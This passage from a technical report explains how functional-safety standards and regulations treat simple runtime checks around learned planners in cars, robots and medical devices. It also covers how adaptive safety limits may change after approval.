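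Grades with similar names are not interchangeable. PL d allows up to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, while a common hardware target for ASIL D is below 10⁻⁸. ISO 26262 also grades hazards differently, by how severe the harm is, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver or others could prevent the harm. A life-threatening hazard in everyday driving is ASIL C if most drivers could prevent the harm and ASIL D if few could. Removing the driver can therefore raise the grade even if the machinery stays the same.

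ISO 26262 bases its timing rule on the fault-tolerant time interval, the time from a fault to the earliest moment at which it could cause a hazardous event. If a fault makes a car drift sideways at 1 m/s when it is 0.7 m from the next lane, the interval is 0.7 s. A system that takes 0.5 s to detect the fault and respond, and then steers back at 5 m/s², stops the drift after another 0.2 s and just meets the limit.

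The safe state is harder to define for a driverless car, because the car has to keep steering and braking after a fault. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) objects that ISO 26262 tacitly treats a vehicle as safe once the faulty function is switched off. The standard's second edition, published later that year, added guidance for functions that must remain available.

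The medical standards leave more to the manufacturer. IEC 80601-2-77 covers "essential performance", the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk to the patient. The standard was amended in 2023, and IEC (2026) has put a draft new version to a vote. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risk and then examine whether the protective measure creates new risks. This last step suits surgical checks well, since a manufacturer that adds a function to freeze the instruments has to consider what happens if they freeze while holding a vessel.

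### Letting a small check carry the requirement

This approach is attractive for learned planners mainly because ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, which lets designers split a safety requirement between two parts. Normally, every part that contributes to a safety goal inherits the goal's grade, so a planner that could cause an ASIL D hazard would have to meet ASIL D. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262*, decomposition requires that each part be able to satisfy the original requirement on its own and that the parts be sufficiently independent. Designers can then replace an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B requirements, or assign ASIL D to one part and ordinary quality management to the other.

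*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of machine learning in cars, reports the argument that safety requirements can be split between a simple "safety cage", which would meet the higher ASIL, and the complex control function, which would need only ordinary quality management. This would save a great deal of work. The prototype modules of Pek, Koschi and Althoff's check came to a few thousand lines of code, which a team can review in full, unlike a neural network with billions of parameters.

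*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) lists the error-detection methods in the standard's first edition, which include range checks, plausibility checks and an external monitoring facility. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that safety monitors are common in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants, where they limit how much of a system needs a high degree of trust.

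ISO 26262 contains only the general rule. Researchers infer that a particular check is simple, complete and independent enough to lower the safety requirements on a particular planner. For example, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents its monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and a clear path to certification. That is a claim about how an assessor would apply the standard, and a manufacturer would still have to convince the assessor for each vehicle.

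### Shared perception and incomplete checks

Independence is the weakest point of the argument when the planner and the check use the same perception data. Under ISO 26262, a part that both rely on has to meet the original requirement, before it was split between them. If one neural network supplies the obstacle list for both, that network needs ASIL D, and the designer has moved the hardest verification problem from the planner to perception. The same problem would apply to Waymo's validation layer, to the extent that it relies on the model that also proposes the trajectories.

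A designer can give the check its own sensors and simpler software, such as a lidar with software that treats any solid object in the car's path as an obstacle. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes monitors that range from comparing lidar and stereo-camera distances to implementing all of RSS. The simplest monitors are easier to verify but cover fewer hazards. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that verifies during operation that redundant parts are independent and diverse. Such checks could help when components change, but they can only find the shared causes of failure that their designers thought of.

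A check must also cover every way the planner could cause the hazard. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a check that tests trajectories only for collisions. Such a check would approve a trajectory that avoids every obstacle but needs more grip than the road offers. Adding friction, traffic rules, hidden pedestrians and construction zones makes the check more complete, but also larger and harder to verify. In the extreme case, it would need to model traffic as well as the planner does.

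This objection is much weaker for the factory arm, because its laser scanner doesn't need to identify what is approaching. A small check is therefore most attractive where a simple measurement captures the whole hazard, and least attractive in dense traffic, where the learned planner is most useful.

### When intervening is a hazard

Because unnecessary hard braking can injure people, ISO 26262 would require one safety goal that the car brake when a collision threatens and another that it not brake hard without reason. The check needs a grade for each goal. In a car with an attentive driver, preventing unwanted hard braking may deserve the higher grade, because the driver can compensate for missing automatic braking but can do little about unwanted braking. In a driverless car, both goals may be ASIL D.

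Under IEC 61508, the failure limit for a check depends on how often the planner calls on it. For a function that operates no more than once a year, the grade limits the probability that it fails when needed, while for one that operates more often or continuously, the grade limits dangerous failures per hour. A check that tests every command belongs in the second group.

A check's failure rate alone does not show whether frequent use is acceptable. Suppose emergency braking works every time, but one stop in 10,000 leads to a rear-end collision with injuries. If a planner triggers braking once a year per car, a fleet of 1,000 cars has one such collision every ten years. If a new planner triggers it once a day per car, the fleet has about 36 a year, although the check is as reliable as before. Counting interventions would therefore be as important as calculating the failure rate.

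### Standards for learned planners and learned checks

TR 5469 classifies AI by its relation to the safety function. The last column of the table applies these definitions to runtime checks and is an inference, not part of TR 5469.

| Usage level | Definition in TR 5469 | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where AI can make automated decisions about its function | A learned check that blocks commands |
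| A2 | Part of the safety system, without such decisions | A learned diagnosis of a dirty camera |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with or without automated decisions about the function | A program that searches for dangerous test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A learned planner that often triggers the check |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A learned scheduler that runs in a separate computer and cannot command movement |

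A second scale classifies the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, but Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps. When the report appeared, no known methods could reduce the risk of Class III technology sufficiently at any level from A1 to C. Deep-learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III. Existing methods suffice for every class only at Level D, which is also the only level where the scheme allows a model to continue learning in service.

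The small-check approach therefore depends heavily on the line between Levels C and D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places its AI at Level D because the AI only informs operators, while an independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic carries out the safety function. A planner that moves a car is harder to place at Level D. TR 5469 gives AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of Level C, and a planner does this when it proposes dangerous movements. On this reading, a Class III planner would have no recognised path even if its check were entirely conventional.

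The report's scope explicitly includes conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. If such a function can safely refuse a dangerous proposal in every cycle, as it can on a factory arm that can stop at any moment, the number of dangerous proposals is irrelevant. The number does matter for a car on a motorway, where each emergency stop adds risk.

TR 5469 does not rule out a learned check. Simple boundaries on a planner's inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in its training data, and simple limits on its outputs may restrict it so much that it only reproduces the limiter's behaviour. Learned monitors could do better in both cases, but they can give wrong outputs with high confidence, and the designer has to justify how independent they are of the planner. TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware for the monitor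 and the planner. Two networks trained separately on images from the same city could still both fail to recognise a type of vehicle that never appears there.

The report contains guidance but no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko Digital notes. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. In BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the scope of the guidance part again includes conventional functions that protect AI systems. The examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

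The general standard, IEC 61508, is also changing. Voting on its third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the catalogue entry of IEC (2026) for Part 1 still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gave early 2027 as the expected availability date. Part 1 clarifies how AI relates to its scope but refers readers elsewhere for further guidance, so it will probably not settle how to verify a learned check. The changes to Parts 2 and 3 matter more for conventional checks. Part 2 gains requirements on common-cause failures, according to IEC. Part 3 moves the analysis of software failures to the architectural design phase (IEC, 2026). At that stage, engineers can still easily separate the planner from the check.

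In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) for safety-related systems that include AI in production road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is an interim document that needs less agreement than a full standard. The contents list in a draft, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), includes examples of architectural measures. ISO had also considered a second part with general requirements, but it gave that proposal the stage code for abandoned projects on 16 March 2026.

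UL 4600 (third edition, March 2023) is a US standard for autonomous products. Koopman, who proposed the micro-ODDs described earlier, led its drafting. The developer has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor reviews it. The standard doesn't assign integrity levels or prescribe an architecture, and it permits a learned check if the argument for it holds. That argument may have to be modest. The template for a monitored AI component in *Safety Case Templates* is meant to justify safe deployment, or at least to show that the monitor makes the whole system safer. The second claim is easier to support, but it doesn't establish that the system is safe enough.

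## What standards and regulators allow to change after approval

An assessor approves a safety limit once, but an adaptive limit keeps changing afterwards. How much freedom standards and regulators allow depends on the kind of change. A calculated limit follows a fixed rule, such as a formula that sets the maximum speed from a measured distance, so it changes only when the measurements do. With a mode switch, a person or the machine selects one of several limits that the assessor has already approved. A learned rule itself changes in service, because the machine keeps learning or the manufacturer sends an update.

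Calculated limits, such as those used in speed and separation monitoring, which ISO 10218 covers, are the least controversial. The assessor examines the formula, the sensors and the stopping times, and by approving them approves every speed the formula can produce.

### Safeguards that switch off on purpose

Muting is the automatic, temporary suspension of a safeguard. For example, a light curtain may guard the opening of a cell that stacks goods on pallets. The machine normally stops when anything breaks the beams, but full pallets have to pass through. The control system identifies a pallet by the order and timing in which it covers sensors near the curtain, then ignores the curtain until the pallet has passed.

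ISO 13849-1 allows muting only if something else protects people in the meantime and the safeguard returns when muting ends. Here the pallet protects people by blocking the opening, provided it leaves no gap wide enough for a person. The muting circuit must also be reliable enough not to weaken the safety function it suspends. If muting depended on a single sensor, a jacket hung over it could mute the curtain all day, so designers use at least two independent signals and a time limit.

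Operating modes let a person decide which safeguards apply. Some work requires someone inside the fence while the machine moves. One example is troubleshooting, for which people often bypass safeguards. If a mode lets a machine run with a guard open, EU machinery law requires the mode selector to disable all other modes. The machine may then make hazardous movements only while someone holds a control, and only in conditions that reduce the risk, such as low speed. Its own sensors must not be able to trigger a movement.

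Robot arms have a mode of this kind for programming, with a top speed of 0.25 m/s and an enabling switch. The arm moves only while the operator holds the switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. If the operator takes 0.3 s to react, the factory arm in the earlier example travels about 11 cm before it stops at the programming speed, compared with 1.2 m at its normal 2 m/s.

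Muting is the closer precedent for an adaptive limit because the machine loosens the protection automatically. It works because a pallet is easy to recognise and physically blocks the opening. If a car loosens a limit because its sensors detect a dry road, nothing physical replaces the lost protection when the sensors are wrong.

A machine might also need a temporary mode after a fault. In 2019, ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, described such time-limited operation in a degraded condition, which no standard covered at the time. The manufacturer would have to specify in advance how long the machine may continue and under what restrictions.

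### What IEC 61508 advises against

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, rates design techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, report that it rates fault correction by artificial intelligence and dynamic reconfiguration as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. At SIL 1, the standard neither recommends AI nor advises against it, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*.

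Designers who use a technique with this rating should justify it, Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, so the rating is not quite a ban. Lundteigen still concludes that the standard's 2010 edition does not permit AI, probably because a convincing justification would be hard to write. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the reasons for the standard's position include the need for predictable behaviour, simplicity and a design that engineers can verify and test.

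Both entries concern repairs after a fault. Dynamic reconfiguration means that a system moves its functions to the remaining hardware when part of it fails. Neither entry seems to cover a speed limit that falls as a person approaches, because that is not a repair. Braband and Schäbe make a similar distinction for AI. They argue that AI that is part of the control function is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault.

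One proposal is to treat the model's mistakes as random failures and give the model part of the permitted failure rate. In the separation-monitor example, the hardware used 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ of the 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures allowed per hour, which left 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ for a learned person detector. If five people entered the protective field every hour, the detector could miss at most about one entry in 35 million.

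Ordinary change control probably restricts adaptive limits more than either entry does. Lundteigen notes that changing a setpoint, the value at which a safety function acts, may require engineers to revise the hazard and risk assessment. A machine that changes its own setpoint cannot wait for that revision, so the original assessment has to cover every value the machine might use and the conditions in which it might use each one.

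The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring some AI within its scope. According to BSI, the draft of Part 1 covers Class I technology, and also Class II when combined with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* also mentions Class III but does not give the terms on which the standard would accept it. The draft of Part 3 that IEC (2025) circulated for voting keeps the guide to selecting techniques as a mandatory annex. Only the final text will confirm whether the two "not recommended" ratings remain.

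### Controllers that adjust to the patient

IEC 60601-1-10 covers medical controllers that measure something about the patient and adjust the treatment to reach a target. For example, a ventilator might adjust the oxygen concentration according to the patient's blood oxygen level. Even if the control rule is fixed, patients respond differently, and one patient's response can change within hours. The manufacturer therefore has to examine how the controller behaves across this range of responses, including how far it overshoots the target and how long it takes to settle. The manufacturer also has to define a fallback mode.

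Suppose the sensor slips and reports 80% oxygen saturation when the true value is 95%. The controller raises the oxygen, which can harm a premature baby. A cap on the controller's output limits the harm, and a comparison with a second measurement might reveal the fault. The ventilator could then return to the last reliable setting and call a nurse, which would be safer than switching off the oxygen.

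Stopping a surgical robot may also be unsafe. A limit on instrument motion would probably fall outside this standard unless the robot were controlling a physiological variable. The standard is still a useful model for a force limit that adapts to tissue, because it requires the manufacturer to study how patients vary before the controller adapts to any of them.

### What EU law lets a machine learn

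The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz (2023), a maker of safety controls. The regulation excludes cars. Under it, software that performs a safety function can count as a safety component if the manufacturer sells it separately.

The regulation treats a later change as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it adds a hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A robot can therefore adjust its speed within the range its manufacturer assessed, however often it does so, without being substantially modified, but a factory that raises the top of that range may be making a substantial modification.

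The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires a third-party conformity assessment for six categories of product, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Annex III also requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A learned rule can therefore adjust a limit within the approved range, but it cannot extend the range to speeds that might be hazardous.

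The definition of a self-evolving component is less clear. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that the term covers any component whose behaviour comes from machine learning, even if the learning ended before sale. On that reading, a person detector that no longer changes would need a third-party assessment. This is a commentator's interpretation, and "evolving" could as easily mean that the behaviour changes in service. A manufacturer that relies on this narrower reading risks having to repeat the assessment.

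The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, but an amending law of July 2026 postponed and rearranged them. AI in products under Section A of the Act's Annex I, which includes medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Machinery moved to Section B, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Act will therefore not apply directly to it, and the European Commission must write requirements for high-risk AI into machinery law by 2 August 2028, according to Paul Weiss. EUROGIP says the change is meant to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that its effect depends on acts the Commission has yet to adopt.

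The AI Act does not treat a change to a system that continues to learn as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and documented it for the original assessment. One such change might be retraining a surgical robot's vision model on new recordings within stated performance limits.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The FDA has a more detailed version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its marketing application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and their effect on benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The agency's guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, and changes that differ between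 hospitals.

Suppose a surgical robot uses a learned model to locate arteries and draws a forbidden region around each one. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model for smoky images if the retrained model still misses no more than 2% of arteries in a fixed test. Using the model for another type of operation would probably require a new application.

A plan like this can let an inadequate model through if the manufacturer keeps testing new versions until one passes. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each. It also needs a way to withdraw an update that passes the test and then performs badly in operating rooms.

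### Software updates in cars

Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Under UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer must determine whether a software update affects anything the approval covers and, if it does, return to the approval authority. If an update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state.

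UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car itself to adapt its speed to bad weather and to road features such as tight bends. It also sets a minimum following distance that grows with speed (about 27 m at 60 km/h). If another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, the automated car must restore the distance at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. The regulation thus covers a car that is suddenly outside its limit, which the proofs for fixed limits do not. Avoiding harsh braking reduces the danger of being hit from behind, but the car has less than the required distance until it has dropped back.

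In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve driving software before release. A company can change a following distance or a braking threshold overnight if the car still meets federal standards. This allowed Waymo to update its whole fleet within weeks of the construction-zone incidents. But no federal regulator had to confirm beforehand that the update worked, and more incidents followed.

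Type approval could catch some bad updates earlier, but it may also delay good ones. This matters most for learned rules, because a company that retrains its model every week could overwhelm an authority that examines each version from scratch.

### Safety arguments that change during operation

Researchers have proposed ways for the machine itself to carry out part of the approval. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) sorts a system's adaptations by how they affect its safety case. The paper's example is a water heater that becomes hazardous if its outflow exceeds 90 °C for more than two seconds.

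| Type | Water-heater example | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the change does not affect safety functions | An independent monitor cuts the power in time, whatever the controller does | The change cannot interfere with the monitor |
| I: every option is safe in all permitted conditions | Ten controller settings, each safe for any permitted water supply | The heater uses only these settings and switches safely |
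| II: each option is safe only in certain conditions | A powerful setting for fast-flowing water below 2 °C | The conditions hold, and violations are either harmless or rare enough |
| III: the system judges new options in service | A new neural network that has passed a set of simulations | The method of judging is suitable, and warning signs trigger a response |

A learned planner behind an independent runtime check belongs to Type 0. Type II requires each change to add constraints on where the system may operate. It seems to suit a limit that loosens on dry roads, but taken literally it excludes the switching back and forth that a car needs, because returning from a dry-road mode to a cautious all-weather mode removes the constraint that the road be dry.

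Conditional safety certificates express the Type II idea in a form that machines can exchange. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The two may come from different manufacturers, so the baler's maker cannot know in advance how reliably a particular tractor responds. Each machine carries a certificate, checked by an expert or independent body, that lists several possible guarantees and the conditions for each. When a farmer connects the machines, the tractor and any extra sensors report which guarantees they can currently give. The baler combines these using simple logical rules and can set a maximum speed to match.

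This resembles choosing automatically among approved modes. An assessor can inspect every combination of conditions, but the certificates help only with variants that someone foresaw.

Dynamic risk management, a broader proposal from the same research institute, also estimates the risk of the current situation. For example, it could adjust the parameters of RSS instead of keeping the values engineers chose during development. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether safety measures for the AI models involved can be as effective as those for conventional software. They therefore keep a conventional last layer that is responsible for safety.

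That last layer has the same trade-off as the fixed outer limit in the friction example. If it is strict enough for a slippery road, the car can't go faster on a dry one, even when the estimated risk is low. The proposal can still make the car drive more cautiously within the fixed limit. To let it drive faster in good conditions, engineers would have to rely on the risk estimate for safety after all.

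Other proposals give the runtime assessment less power. In *ACCESS* (2024), software evaluates parts of the safety case during operation but only reports whether they still hold, and must not take control. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses measurements from operation to revise the risk assessment for an aircraft that taxis autonomously. Both approaches could reveal that an approval has become outdated. However, *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) lists continuing confidence in the assurance measures among the field's significant challenges. For example, if a system counts near misses with the same camera it uses to detect pedestrians, it will record fewer near misses when the camera overlooks more pedestrians, and so appear safer than it is.

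Certifying a very low failure rate statistically can require billions of tests. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying a failure bound for stated conditions and triggering a fallback when a monitor detects that the machine has left them. It gives the example of a bound of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence and calculates the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average. Even with no failures, that formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ independent tests. A sharper calculation for tests without failures still requires 4.6 billion. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) similarly argues that AI can hardly meet the failure targets of integrity levels in practice.

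### One speed limit under all three kinds of change

The warehouse robot from the beginning illustrates how the amount of evidence required grows. It has a delay of 0.25 s and a margin of 0.2 m, and it can brake at 1.6 m/s² on a dry floor and 0.8 m/s² on a wet one.

For a calculated limit, the designer assumes the floor is always wet and lets the speed depend only on the clear distance. The robot may drive at up to 0.95 m/s with 1.0 m clear and up to 1.5 m/s with 2.0 m clear. The manufacturer needs stopping tests with the heaviest load on the most slippery permitted floor, a proven upper bound on the delay, and the scanner's error and failure rate. It must also show that the scanner covers every direction from which someone could enter the aisle, and one assessment then covers all speeds.

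A mode switch lets the robot rely on dry-floor braking when the floor is dry, which raises its speed from 0.95 to 1.25 m/s with 1.0 m clear. The manufacturer then needs stopping tests for both modes and evidence that the robot does not mistake a wet floor for a dry one. By the same reasoning as for muting, whatever selects the mode has to be as reliable as the stopping function, because mistaking a wet floor for a dry one weakens that function. The transition between modes needs separate evidence, because a robot that enters a wet patch at 1.25 m/s with an obstacle 1.0 m away hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s even if it switches modes immediately. The robot can stop before it reaches the patch if a reliable sensor has confirmed that the next 0.8 m of floor is dry.

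With a learned rule, the robot estimates its braking strength from its own stops. Suppose that after some weeks it raises the value for dry floors from 1.6 to 1.9 m/s², which allows a speed of 1.33 m/s with 1.0 m of clear space. The increase may reflect better grip from the new tyres, or a bias because the robot has mostly been stopping without a load. The manufacturer would need evidence that the learning method handles such biases and rejects bad updates, and that the robot can return to the previous value. In the EU, the manufacturer would also need a third-party assessment if the learning component performs a safety function, and the approved range would have to include the new value.

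The new value also needs testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one stop in 10,000 is longer than the formula predicts, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 representative stops with none longer than predicted. One robot making 200 suitable stops a day would take 150 days, and Lundteigen warns that software upgrades can invalidate earlier field data. A fleet could collect the stops faster, but only if its floors, loads and tyres are comparable. The manufacturer could avoid much of this work by capping the learned value at the approved 1.6 m/s². Learning could then slow a robot with worn tyres but never make it faster than the dry-floor mode allows. The robot would still need a reliable way to detect a wet floor, where even a cautious learned value of 1.4 m/s² would be far too high.
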